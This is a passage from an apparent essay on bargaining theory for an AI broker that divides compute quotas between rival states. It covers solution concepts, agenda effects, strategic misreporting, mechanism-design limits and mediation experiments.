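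Review clauses make it easier to sign an agreement under uncertainty. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But Forethought points out that new terms will reflect any imbalance that has developed by then, and that the parties may race to improve their positions before an agreement expires. In the two-period example, a review that recomputed everything would give A the 0.7 and 0.4 that led it to fight. A review limited to technical matters, such as how inspectors count chips, would avoid this.

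Contingent shares may be the most useful of these devices when the size of the shift is uncertain. Suppose A's chance of winning in the second period is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.1. No fixed share would hold in both cases, because A would reject less than 0.3 if its chance were 0.4, and B would reject giving A more than 0.2 if A's chance were 0.1. A contract that gives A 0.5 in the first case and 0.2 in the second would hold in both. A then expects 0.35 in the second period, so it needs at least 0.95 of the quota now.

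With such terms, some agreement is possible unless the chance of the larger fall exceeds two-thirds. Patell and Guest (2026) make a related point about American AI in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could reassure rivals that it wouldn't use a decisive advantage to destroy them. Reassurance would probably fail if rivals were certain that the United States would gain such an advantage and want to use it, but if they are unsure, reassurance only has to reduce their fear enough to make preventive war unattractive.

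The contract has to depend on something both states can observe. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't measure a state's chance of winning a war. Whatever the contract depends on should also be hard for either state to influence, or the contract would reward arming.

Third-party custody could discourage a state from breaking a deal. Suppose A's later chance of winning is 0.1 and the deal gives A a share of 1 now and 0.3 later. In the second period, B gets 0.7 by keeping the deal and 0.8 by fighting. A deposit of just over 0.1, which B loses if it attacks, would remove B's incentive to fight. The custodian would have to keep the deposit out of B's reach even if B won, which is a stronger role than a broker's.

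Patell and Guest list escrow among their more speculative options and identify two problems with penalties in general. A sum that looks enormous today could be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer. A state's intentions could also change, because new leaders take over or because the prospect of dominance changes what the existing leaders want. Patell and Guest therefore also consider measures that would make an attack difficult or impossible, whatever a future government wanted.

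### Whether AI would make commitments easier

Rival states have no enforcer above them, but states have occasionally created one. The American states did so when they gave military power to a federal government. AI could make creating an enforcer easier if a system controlling weapons would follow fixed rules more reliably than any human institution. The two sides' AI systems might inspect each other, train a successor together, or keep the successor's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in joint custody.

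Forethought describes several versions. Each state could install systems that punish its own government for breaking the deal, or both could build an impartial force to enforce it. They could also grow in step, so that neither could gain a decisive lead before the other responded. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited defences, which kept both superpowers vulnerable to retaliation.

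Each version depends on verification that doesn't yet exist. An inspector with access to a system's weights still can't tell how the system will behave, and either state might sabotage a system the two trained together. Two states might accept some doubt if the alternative was war, but they would have to do so before one of them gained a decisive lead. Faster AI progress makes commitment harder because power can shift further before either state can renegotiate.

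Successful enforcement would also be dangerous because it would preserve whatever distribution of power existed when the states signed. Leaders could use it to entrench themselves as well as to keep the peace. Forethought suggests that parties could let a future AI model void a deal if it finds that they seriously misjudged the terms. That would help correct honest mistakes, but the stronger of two rival states could also exploit the clause. If neither state can reopen the agreement, however, any error in the broker's original baseline becomes permanent.

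## Which issues and options are on the table

A broker that has fixed its formula, units and baseline can still change the result by changing which agreements it considers. In the simplest quota problem, the two states' utilities add up to at most 1, and both get 0 without a deal. The states are in identical positions, so an equal split is the obvious answer. Suppose the broker leaves out every deal that gives A more than 0.6. B was unlikely to accept those deals anyway, and the equal split is still available. The table shows A's share under this limit and two others.

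| Most that A can get | Nash | Egalitarian | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Relative utilitarian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | any division |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.286 | 0.4 |

With the limit at 0.6, A's best outcome is 0.6 of the quota and B's is still 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each state the same fraction of its best outcome, so A gets 0.375 and B gets 0.625, which is 62.5% of the maximum for each. The relative utilitarian solution moves in the opposite direction. It rescales A's best outcome to 1, so each unit of compute adds 1.67 to A's rescaled utility and only 1 to B's, and A gets 0.6, the most the list allows. If the broker had broken the original tie with an equal split, removing A's best options would have raised A's share from 0.5 to 0.6.

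All four rules are symmetric, except when there are ties, and the broker applied each correctly. A tester who examined only the formula would find nothing wrong.

### Removing options and adding them

The Nash and egalitarian shares stay at 0.5 under the first three limits because both rules satisfy contraction independence. To move A below 0.5 under either rule, a dishonest drafter has to remove the equal split, as in the last row, and A would probably notice. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the drafter can lower A's share to 0.4 by removing only the deals that give A more than two-thirds, and few negotiators would notice that those deals were gone.

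Because the Nash solution isn't monotonic, a drafter who favours one state could look for options to add that lower the other's utility. But contraction independence limits this tactic. If adding options changes the Nash outcome, the new outcome must be an agreement that was not available before, since otherwise the rule would have chosen it from the smaller set. The losing party can therefore identify the new deal and argue about it. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an added option can shift the outcome from one old agreement to another without being part of either.

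Contraction independence seems a more valuable protection than monotonicity when the broker writes its own list of options, because an omission is much harder to see than an addition. Monotonicity matters more when the options actually change, as when a state builds new data centres. The egalitarian solution satisfies both axioms, but it depends on the units of utility, so someone could steer it by adjusting the scale without changing the list.

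The case for contraction independence also depends on why the options are missing. A might have a maximum of 0.6 because the broker left out the larger shares, or because A has no use for more compute. The feasible set is the same in both cases, so a welfarist rule must treat them alike. Correcting for the omission seems fair in the first case, but in the second B could object that A gets five-sixths of everything it wants while B gets half.

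### Gains and sacrifices

B's objection measures how far each state falls short of its best outcome, whereas the Nash solution measures how much each state gains compared with no deal. *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* describes a real negotiation that depended on this difference. Nalebuff's company was negotiating with a firm 2,000 times its size, which could buy ingredients so cheaply that a deal would save $5 million. The larger firm wanted $4 million of it. The money would transform the small company and hardly matter to the large one, so an 80–20 split would give both about the same gain in utility.

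Nalebuff's side replied that if the money mattered so little to the larger firm, that firm could easily give up 80% of it. The larger firm would then fall $4 million short of its ideal and the small company $1 million short, sacrifices about equal in utility. Each side had used the same facts and a reasonable principle to claim $4 million. The larger firm eventually bought the company.

The Nash solution would have given each side $2.5 million whichever way they argued, because both valued money linearly and the solution doesn't depend on the units. The two perspectives give different results when the efficient agreements don't form a single straight line from one party's best outcome to the other's. In Nalebuff's example, Abe and Bea divide a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, while Abe is full after two-thirds. The Nash solution gives each of them half.

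Nalebuff applies Nash's axioms to sacrifices by measuring each person's loss from their ideal. Abe and Bea together want one and two-thirds servings but have only one, so they must give up two-thirds between them. Treating them symmetrically means each gives up a third, which leaves Abe with a third and Bea with two-thirds. The next table compares the results and adds A's share of the quota in an almost identical problem, where A can get at most 0.6.

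| Rule | Abe's share of the broccoli | Fraction of ideal, Abe | Fraction of ideal, Bea | A's share of the quota |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash, from gains | 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Nash, from sacrifices | 0.333 | 50% | 67% | 0.3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.4 | 60% | 60% | 0.375 |
| Relative utilitarian | 0.667 | 100% | 33% | 0.6 |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky and relative utilitarian solutions each need only one row because they select the same agreement whether we measure gains or sacrifices, a property Nalebuff calls perspective invariance. If both parties get 60% of their ideals, both also give up 40%. Likewise, the agreement with the largest total of rescaled gains has the smallest total of rescaled sacrifices.

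Nalebuff blames contraction independence for the Nash solution's failure. Nash first supposes that Abe wants the whole serving, in which case each person would get half, and then keeps that answer for the real Abe, who wants less. Nalebuff paraphrases Abe's position as "don't penalize me for wanting less" and finds it unsettling, since Abe gets credit for giving up broccoli he never wanted. The sacrifice version takes an equally doubtful step by adding options that Abe likes less than no deal.

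Nalebuff therefore applies contraction independence only when both parties' best outcomes stay the same and every option is at least as good for both as no deal. Combined with efficiency, scale invariance, symmetry and a continuity condition, this weaker axiom allows any agreement from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to the relative utilitarian one. For the quota with a limit of 0.6, A could get anything from 0.375 to 0.6. Further axioms can select either end. One requires a party that receives something without any loss to the other to return an equal amount, partly in benefits and partly in sacrifices. This axiom leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

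*Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* (Rachmilevitch 2011) gives a related argument for that solution. An arbitrator who can't choose between equal gains and equal losses might at least guarantee each party the smaller of the amounts it would get under the two principles. For two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only scale-invariant rule that always does this. The proof uses units in which both parties' best outcomes are equal. Equal gains and equal losses then lead to the same agreement, so the rule must choose it. Converting back to the original units gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome.

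In *On perspective invariance in bargaining* (2026), Peters replies to Nalebuff by proposing a different version of contraction independence, under which an extension of the Nash solution is perspective invariant. Ahangari, Yousefi and Ghambari restate the result in *Perspective-Invariant Nash Bargaining in Supply Chains*. The extended rule maximises the product of gains in problems about gains, and a mirror-image rule maximises the product of sacrifices in problems about sacrifices. Peters also derives a perspective-invariant version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from a restricted form of monotonicity. So perspective invariance doesn't rule out Nash's approach altogether. Whether it counts against the Nash solution depends on which removed options one considers irrelevant, which was already in dispute.

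One asymmetry favours gains. Nalebuff acknowledges that talks can end with both sides gaining nothing, whereas the two sides usually can't both get their ideal. The difference is large for rival states, because the participation constraint depends on what happens if talks fail. Still, a government defending a treaty at home will have to explain what it gave up, and laboratory results have supported each perspective at different times.

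### Joining issues

So far the states have had only compute to divide. Negotiators often put several issues into one package, a practice known as issue linkage. Suppose A and B must also divide the posts on the body that inspects data centres. Each state spreads 100 points over the two issues. A values all the compute at 70 and all the posts at 30, and B's values are the reverse.

If the broker splits each issue equally, each state gets 35 + 15 = 50 points. If A takes all the compute and B all the posts, each gets 70. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian and utilitarian solutions all select this trade, but only if the broker considers the issues together. Each state gains 20 points from the trade, which is more than most of the differences between formulas.

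The rules can differ on who benefits when linkage makes a trade possible. In another of Nalebuff's examples, two people divide a scoop of broccoli and a scoop of beets. If neither likes beets, they split the broccoli and each gets a utility of 0.5. If the first person instead values each scoop at 0.5, while the second still cares only about broccoli, the Nash solution gives the first person all the beets and the second all the broccoli. Their utilities are then 0.5 and 1, so the second person gets the entire benefit. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person a utility of 0.667. Nalebuff prefers to share the benefit because it comes from the difference between their tastes, to which both people contribute.

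A broker that links issues must also decide what belongs in the package. Suppose A already holds a stockpile of chips that would be worth 40 points to either state. If the broker counts the stockpile in A's baseline, A keeps all 40 points, but if the broker pools it with the other issues as though nobody owned it, each state gets 20.

A would reject the second proposal on its own, since it can keep its chips by refusing, but it might accept the proposal as part of the larger package. If the stockpile is pooled, the Nash and egalitarian solutions give each state 90 points, and A would sign because it has only 40 without a deal. If the stockpile is instead counted in A's baseline, the same rules give A 110 and B 70. Adding the stockpile to the agenda therefore leaves A 20 points worse off without violating its participation constraint. Pooling the chips could be justified if A acquired them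 unfairly, which it might have, but the broker should argue for that openly instead of deciding it through the choice of agenda.

### Bargaining in stages

Large negotiations usually settle some issues before others. Kalai asked which bargaining rules give the same final result however the parties divide the negotiation into stages. His axiom applies when a larger set of options contains a smaller one and both have the same disagreement point. It requires the same agreement whether the parties apply the rule directly to the larger set, or apply it to the smaller set first and use that result as the disagreement point for the larger one.

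Only the proportional solutions, including the egalitarian one, satisfy the axiom together with some milder conditions. These rules keep the parties' gains in a fixed ratio, so each stage moves the parties further along the same straight line on the graph, and an interim agreement doesn't change the final one. Under the other rules, the direction depends on the options available at each stage.

In the example with compute and inspection posts, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each state 70 points if the broker considers both issues at once. If the broker starts with compute, the first stage gives A 35 and B 15. Applying the solution to the full package, with that result as the starting point, then gives A 73.7 and B 61.3. Starting with the posts swaps the two totals, so A would want to discuss compute first and B would want to discuss it last.

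The Nash solution gives each state 70 in either order here, but only because the trade is at a sharp corner of the feasible set. In the running example, splitting the quota between two rounds instead of settling it in one gives the cautious B a larger share under the Nash solution. Under the egalitarian solution, if B's utility is √(1 − x), B gets 0.382 of the quota with either one round or two.

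Kalai's result that the egalitarian solution does not depend on the order of the agenda holds only if later stages can reopen earlier ones. Applied to compute alone, the egalitarian solution gives A 30% and B 70%, which is worth 21 points to each. If the talks then extend to the posts and the compute split can be reopened, the states can trade B's compute for A's posts and reach 70 points each. If the broker treats the first stage as final, the egalitarian solution gives each state only 42 points, less than the 50 each would get from splitting both issues equally.

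*Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* qualifies Kalai's result by showing that a weaker version of the axiom also admits the utilitarian solution, restricted to agreements that both parties would accept. So a designer who gives up the full axiom has at least one other rule to consider.

Proportional rules have a further advantage when the states don't yet know which agreements will be possible. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, considers parties who know that some options are available and are waiting to learn about others. For example, the states might want an interim deal to protect them if talks collapse while they are still testing a chip-monitoring device that would allow a more ambitious treaty. Rachmilevitch's axiom requires that some interim deal improve both fallbacks without changing the agreement the parties would finally reach,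 whether or not the new options appear. Only the proportional solutions satisfy this axiom together with three mild conditions. The parties don't have to agree on how likely the new options are. Under the Nash solution, an interim deal that preserves the final agreement in one case will often change it in the other, which gives one state a reason to hold out.

O'Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004), in *Bargaining with an agenda*, take the agenda as given and have the parties work through it in very small steps. At each step, the ratio of the parties' gains equals the rate at which they can currently exchange one party's utility for the other's. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions lead to the same path once the steps are small enough. If the broker releases the compute quota in small increments, the states split each increment equally and B ends up with half, however risk-averse it is.

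The result depends only on how each state ranks the outcomes. Shapley's theorem rules this out for two parties in a single bargaining problem, so the agenda takes the place of the information the broker would otherwise need about each state's preferences over gambles. The choice of agenda therefore matters a great deal, and O'Neill and colleagues point to other research that treats it as a bargaining problem of its own. An AI broker that chose the agenda by itself would be deciding that problem for both states.

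### When the broker drafts the options

Human mediators also choose which proposals to write down, but an AI broker that generates thousands of possible treaties and shows the states only three can influence the outcome much more. It might do so unintentionally, for instance because its training data contains many more treaties drafted by one side's allies than by the other's.

The simplest way to steer the outcome is to omit an issue. If the broker in the earlier example leaves out the inspection posts and splits the compute equally, A gets 35 points and B gets 15, which is 35 fewer than in the full trade for A and 55 fewer for B. The choice of issues can be the main dispute, as it was at the Geneva talks in 2024. A broker there that treated export controls as outside its remit would have sided with the United States.

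Indivisible goods also let the drafter influence the outcome. Suppose the states must decide who hosts a single large computing centre, worth 100 points to the host and nothing to the other state. The broker proposes a compromise, worth 60 points to A and 40 to B, in which A hosts and B receives guaranteed access. If the only other options are to give the centre outright to A or to B, the Nash and egalitarian solutions both select the compromise. But the broker could just as easily have proposed the reverse, with B as host, so by offering only one version it decided which state gets the extra 20 points.

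A lottery between the two outright claims would give each state an expected 50 points and remove the advantage. But Rachmilevitch notes that parties may have no way to randomise, or may consider some issues too important to settle by gambling. The feasible set is then no longer convex, and standard proofs for the Nash solution don't apply directly, though Rachmilevitch's result for proportional rules still holds. In the example, the broker could also list both versions and ask the states to decide between them, or have them take turns as host.

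A state can also change the list by calling a matter non-negotiable. Suppose B says it will never accept less than 0.4 of the quota. The broker could treat this as a limit on the available deals, as in the original example, and then the Nash solution would give A 0.5 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give A 0.375. Or it could treat 0.4 as B's fallback, and then both solutions would give A only 0.3. The first treatment is usually better, because a state's refusal to discuss something isn't evidence that it could obtain it alone. But B can still gain under the first treatment by demanding enough. If B insists on at least 0.7, A can get no more than 0.3 under any rule.

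The two states may also agree on a deal that harms others. Suppose a plan to buy up the supply of advanced chips gives A and B 55 points each instead of 50, but leaves a third state 30 points worse off. If points are comparable across states, the plan lowers the total by 20. All the rules still favour it, because the two-party problem counts only A and B, and both gain. The broker could exclude deals that cause serious harm to outsiders, or it could invite the third state to the talks. Inviting it has a theoretical drawback as well as a diplomatic one. Rachmilevitch proves that with three or more parties, no scale-invariant rule can guarantee each party the smaller of its equal-gain and equal-loss amounts, so one of the better arguments for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would no longer apply.

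### Detecting a slanted list

The label test from the beginning can catch some of this if it covers the drafting. A tester should swap everything about the two states except their labels, let the broker write a new list, and check that the options have swapped too. Swapping the states' utilities on a fixed list tests only the formula. In the computing-centre example, the full test would expose a broker biased towards A, which would draft the version with A as host both times. It would still miss a bias towards the stronger state.

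Each state can also have its own AI delegate draft a list of options. The broker can then apply its rule to its own list and to all three lists combined. Under the Nash solution, if the outcome changes, the new outcome must be a deal that the broker had missed or left out, and the states can ask why. The comparison is less informative under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, where a state has a reason to add deals that exaggerate its own best case. If A can really use only 0.6 of the quota, an implausible building plan that seemed to let it use everything would raise its share from 0.375 to 0.5. Someone would have to check that each added option is feasible. Independent drafting is also a weaker check if all three systems learned from similar data, since they may overlook the same options.

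Another safeguard is to have a system draft the list without knowing how much each state values each issue. It then can't easily tilt the list towards one state, but it also can't easily find the trade worth 70 points to each. A reasonable compromise would be for the states to agree on the issues, the treatment of existing assets and the rules for excluding deals before the broker learns their valuations, and then let it search freely within those limits.

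The broker should record every option it discards and why, and report how the outcome changes when inspectors restore the discarded options, split the package or change the order of business. For the quota with a limit of 0.6, the report would show that the limit reduced A's share by an eighth of the quota under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution but did not reduce it under the Nash solution. A would then know the limit was worth disputing. These checks work only on options somebody has thought of, so a state with a capable team of its own will be better protected than one that relies on the broker for ideas.

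## Misreported preferences and concealed strength

The calculations so far assume that the broker knows how each state values compute and what each could get without a deal. In practice it would learn much of this from the states, and each state can work out how its answers will affect its share. Suppose A's utility is x and B's is √(1 − x), as in the running example. If both report honestly, the Nash solution gives A 0.667 of the quota. If B claims to be risk-neutral, A gets 0.5 and B's share rises from 0.333 to 0.5.

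A procedure is incentive compatible when no party gains by misreporting what it knows or wants. The Nash solution is not incentive compatible when it is applied to whatever the states report.

### Pretending to be bold

Kıbrıs works through a small version of the resulting game for the tariff talks. Applied to the quota, it gives A these shares.

| | B claims to be risk-neutral | B claims √(1 − x) |
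| --- | --- | --- |
| A claims to be risk-neutral | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| A claims √x | 0.333 | 0.5 |

Each state does better by claiming to be risk-neutral, whatever the other claims. Crawford and Varian (1979) showed in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* that if the parties may claim any degree of risk aversion, claiming the least possible is a dominant strategy. When they are dividing a single good, both claim linear utilities and each gets half.

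The Nash solution compares percentage changes in utility, which are smaller for a cautious state. Reporting linear utility gives B the strongest case for more compute at every possible division, so B can choose this report without knowing A's.

Claiming to be risk-neutral is also the best strategy under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because a linear report makes B's share look like the smallest possible fraction of its maximum. In the running example, the two solutions differ by 0.05 if the states report honestly and coincide if they report strategically.

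These lies waste no compute, and they stop the rule from giving a cautious state a smaller share, but a cautious state that tells the truth still gets less. A broker could avoid this by treating both states as risk-neutral instead of asking about their attitudes to risk. This would give the same equal split without rewarding dishonesty.

The result depends on the broker rejecting claims to enjoy risk. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, allows such claims and uses a coin toss to award everything to one party if the reports don't produce a convex feasible set. Any division that both parties like at least as much as the toss can then be an equilibrium, in which neither party gains by changing only its own claim. In the running example, A's share could range from 0.5 to 0.75. A gets 0.75 if it can commit to its claim first, and 0.5 if B can. Gómez accepts that an arbitrator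 might reasonably ban claims to enjoy risk, but notes that the ban favours the more cautious party. In the example, the ban gives A 0.5, which is the end of the range that B prefers.

Other bargaining rules reward different lies. Suppose A reports a linear utility under the relative utilitarian solution, and B claims to have no use for more than 0.9 of the quota. Up to that point, any share of the quota adds 1.11 times as much to B's rescaled utility as it would to A's, so B gets 0.9. A can protect itself by claiming to have no use for more than half the quota, because B then cannot get more than half with any risk-averse report.

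B gains under the egalitarian solution by understating how much an agreement benefits it, and under the utilitarian solution by overstating it. If B's utility is again k√(1 − x), reporting a k of 0.5 instead of 2 cuts A's egalitarian share from 0.828 to 0.390. B's choices could not expose the lie, because both values of k represent the same preferences. A broker using either rule therefore has to get its utility scale from a source other than the states.

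### Whether the rule still matters

When a negotiation covers several issues, a state can also misreport which ones it cares about. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) models this misreporting as a game, for a class of rules that includes Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky. The equilibria always include the outcomes of a market in which both parties receive equal budgets and buy shares of each issue at prices that match demand to supply.

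Recall the example in which A values all the compute at 70 points and all the inspection posts at 30, and B's values are the reverse. If each issue costs 50 and each state has a budget of 50, A buys the compute, B buys the posts, and each gets 70 points. In the equilibrium that supports this trade, both states claim to value the two issues equally, so the formula shows the broker no gain from trading one for the other. The trade happens only because Sobel's game also lets the parties choose how to break ties.

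Strategic reporting can again protect a cautious state. If B's utility were the fourth root of its points, honest reports under the Nash solution would give A 80 points and B 46.7. Strategic reports can instead lead to a market outcome, where neither state gets less than 50 points because its budget always buys half of everything. If compute costs 30 and the posts cost 70, for example, A gets 78.6 points and B gets 50. This market outcome isn't unique, because Sobel's definition also allows prices at which a state would like more of an issue than exists. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel finds that these market outcomes are equilibria under the relative utilitarian solution too.

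*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs 2002) extends the result to parties that begin with their own holdings and bargain over exchanging them. When both report linear utilities in equilibrium, every efficient rule that respects the participation constraint leads to the same set of outcomes, even a rule that always favours A. The two reports agree on the relative value of the goods, so they show no surplus above what the parties already hold, and the rule has nothing to divide. The outcomes still depend heavily on the initial holdings, so the choice of baseline can matter under strategic reporting even when the choice of formula doesn't.

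This result is a serious challenge to choosing a formula carefully, but it covers only equilibria with linear reports, and Gómez notes that Sobel found a reasonable equilibrium of a different kind. It can fail for public goods, such as a joint safety laboratory, when a party would accept having none of one good. It also requires each state to anticipate the other's report correctly, which rival governments often couldn't do.

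### Exaggerating the chance of victory

A state can also misreport its fallback. In the earlier example, A would win a war with probability 0.7, and the war would cost each state 0.1. The true fallbacks are therefore 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, and both states would prefer a deal to war if it gave A a share between 0.6 and 0.8.

If A claims that its chance is 0.8 and B is honest, a broker that splits the surplus equally gives A 0.75 instead of 0.7. If B claims that A's chance is 0.6 and A is honest, A gets 0.65. Each state therefore gains 0.05 if only it exaggerates. If both exaggerate, the reported fallbacks are 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to the whole quota, so the broker finds no surplus even though the states could save 0.2 by agreeing.

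Only one division, 0.7 for A, still satisfies both reports, and the broker could propose it. If either state had claimed slightly more, no division would have satisfied both. Each state does best to claim everything beyond the fallback the other has reported. Any two claims that add up to 1 are therefore an equilibrium, provided A's is between 0.6 and 0.8. The reports now function as demands, and the formula no longer affects the division. When the states can't predict each other's demands, they will sometimes together ask for too much, and the broker will wrongly conclude that no deal exists.

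If the broker discounted every claim, states would exaggerate more to offset the discount, and an honest state would lose out. The broker also can't tell from the reports alone whether a state is lying or sincerely overconfident.

### The cost of making honesty worthwhile

A broker might hope to design a procedure in which each party does best by telling the truth. By the revelation principle, it can consider only such procedures without losing any outcome that another procedure could achieve. For any bargaining game, the broker can instead ask the parties for their private information in confidence, work out what each would have done in the game, and impose the same result. If a party could gain by lying to the broker, its strategy in the original game would not have been its best one.

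*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) uses this principle to prove that even the best procedure must sometimes miss a worthwhile trade. In its model, a seller owns one indivisible object that a buyer may want. Each knows only its own valuation, the two valuations are independent, and their possible ranges overlap. If either party can refuse and nobody adds outside money, no procedure can both make honesty an equilibrium and complete every worthwhile trade.

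Suppose B holds a permit for one large training run, and each state values it at anything from zero to $1 billion, with all values equally likely. If A buys the permit, the broker can charge A the value B reported and pay B the value A reported. Honesty is then best for both states, because each state's own report decides only whether the trade happens. But someone has to cover the difference between the two payments, which equals the entire gain from the trade. This subsidy averages one-sixth of a billion dollars per negotiation, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy is enough.

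Without a subsidy, B sells A the permit under the best procedure only when A values it at least $250 million more than B does. This captures 84% of the possible gains but misses 44% of the worthwhile trades. In one simple game that achieves this, each state names a price, and if A's is higher they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, B asks for $517 million when it values the permit at $400 million, and A offers $483 million when it values the permit at $600 million, so with these values they don't trade.

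The theorem has exceptions. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 completes every worthwhile trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* gives natural examples of efficient trade when utility doesn't rise in proportion to money, and Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study when efficient trade is possible with two assets. But a broker that sometimes misses a worthwhile deal may be doing as well as any broker could.

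The axioms also need revising when information is private, because the feasible set then contains procedures instead of agreements. *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (Myerson, 1984) generalises the Nash solution to this case. One of its axioms resembles contraction independence. Another requires, roughly, that if tossing a coin to decide who dictates the terms is efficient, that procedure counts as a solution. The resulting procedures are incentive compatible, and are efficient and equitable when measured in "virtual" utilities, which adjust each party's actual utility to account for the constraints needed to prevent lying. For instance, if a weak A is tempted to pose as strong, the adjustment gives weight to terms that a strong A would accept but that would not tempt a weak A to pose as strong.

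De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen connect Myerson's solution to actual bargaining in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (2020). In their model, private information becomes verifiable by the time the parties carry out the agreement, so the terms can depend on it. As the frictions in their bargaining game disappear, the efficient outcomes belong to Myerson's solution under mild conditions. Like the contingent shares in the section on shifting power, such terms could depend on the number of chips a state owns but not on its willingness to fight.

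### A mediator that keeps a state guessing

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) examines how well a mediator can do when states hide their military strength. It explains why a mediator can work despite being as powerless as the one that reduced arming in the earlier example.

Suppose each state is equally likely to be strong or weak, and war destroys 30% of the prize. Two equally strong states each expect half of what remains, or 0.35 of the prize. A strong state always beats a weak one and gets 0.7. Each state reports its strength privately, and the mediator follows this published programme.

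| Reports | Mediator's response |
| --- | --- |
| Both weak | Proposes an equal split |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.7 for the strong state five times in eight, otherwise an equal split |
| Both strong | Proposes an equal split half the time, otherwise walks away and war follows |

A weak state expects a payoff of 0.4375 whether it tells the truth or claims to be strong, so it has no reason to lie. Claiming to be strong would win it more against a weak rival but would risk a war against a strong one.

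A strong state would reject an equal split if it knew that its rival was weak. But when it receives that offer, the chance that its rival is weak is three in seven. Its expected payoff from fighting is therefore 3/7 × 0.7 + 4/7 × 0.35 = 0.5, the same as the equal split. If every state reports honestly and accepts its offer, the chance of peace is 87.5%.

An arbitrator that could enforce its rulings would do no better than the mediator. It would give a strong state 0.625 against a weak one, but the strong state would refuse that share if it were free to fight for 0.7. The mediator can't impose 0.625, so it uses a mixture of 0.7 and 0.5 that has the same average. Hörner and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds throughout their model.

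The states can't reproduce the result by talking to each other, because a strong state that hears its rival admit weakness will insist on 0.7. In this example, honestly telling each other their strength gives them at most an 80% chance of peace, even with a shared randomising device. Hörner and colleagues point to practical precedents for confidentiality in the "shuttle diplomacy" of Henry Kissinger and Jimmy Carter, who met each side separately.

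The mediator's advantage over direct talks depends on its ability to walk away and on the states hiding something that affects what a war would be worth to their rival. Other researchers found no advantage when each state hides only its own cost of fighting.

### The mediator in the laboratory

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested this mediator on 144 people, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. In each of 12 sessions, 12 participants repeatedly formed random, anonymous pairs to divide 100 points, which shrank to 70 if they fought. Half of the sessions used the example above, and the rest lowered the probability of being strong to one-third. After practice rounds, participants played 20 rounds with direct messages, 20 with a computer mediator whose programme stayed on display, and 30 in groups of three, taking turns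 as mediator.

| | Strong half the time | Strong a third of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak players who admitted it, direct messages | 31% | 30% |
| Weak players who admitted it, computer mediator | 57% | 64% |
| Peace, direct messages | 57% | 49% |
| Peace, computer mediator | 55% | 46% |
| Peace, human mediator | 50% | 40% |
| Peace under the computer mediator in theory | 87.5% | 78% |

Confidentiality made weak players much more honest, as the theory predicts, but it did not produce more peace, partly because many weak players still claimed to be strong and so the mediator walked away more often. Where strong players were common, those who had honestly reported their strength also rejected more than a third of the equal splits they were offered.

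Those rejections point to a weakness in the design. The programme leaves a strong player exactly indifferent between an equal split and a fight, so any lying by weak players makes fighting the better choice. If one weak player in ten claims to be strong, fighting is worth 0.503 to a strong player who receives an equal offer. Each strong player also has less reason to accept if other strong players are likely to refuse. If all strong players refused equal offers, the chance of peace would fall to 56% even with honest reports. In the laboratory, strong players accepted nearly 60% of these offers. Casella and colleagues found that participants' mistakes usually reduced their own payoffs only slightly, but together caused many more fights.

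A broker could accept a slightly lower chance of peace under honest reporting in exchange for a margin of safety against lying. If it proposes an equal split to a strong and a weak state only 25% of the time, and to two strong states 40% of the time, that chance falls from 87.5% to 85%. But a strong state then prefers an equal split to fighting even if up to a third of weak states lie, provided that other strong states accept too. Participants in the experiment lied somewhat more often than that, so a broker would need a wider margin with them.

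The experiment is weaker evidence about governments, which have expert advisers and far more at stake. Still, a government would have to believe that its rival was reporting honestly, and the theoretically best mediator requires almost complete confidence in that.

### Favouring one of two identical states

An unequal split can be the best proposal even when the broker has no reason to think the two states differ. *A Neutral Mediator's Favoritism between Symmetric Potential Adversaries* (Kamranzadeh and Zheng, 2018) models a mediator that proposes a division without first asking the parties for reports. If either party refuses, they fight a contest in which neither recovers the effort it spends. The mediator aims to maximise the parties' combined payoff, including what they expect from a fight.

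Suppose each state has an 82% chance of being weak, and effort costs a weak state three times as much as a strong one. Under an equal split, strong states always refuse and weak ones occasionally do, so the chance of peace is 58% and the states' combined expected payoff is 0.82 of the prize. The best lopsided proposal offers one state 0.55 of the prize and the other 0.45. The favoured state always accepts, whether strong or weak, so only the other can start a fight. The chance of peace rises to 79% and the combined expected payoff to 0.92.

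The bias also makes a fight less destructive. When the disfavoured state refuses, both sides learn that it is probably strong. Its rival expects to lose and makes less effort, so the strong state needs less effort to win.

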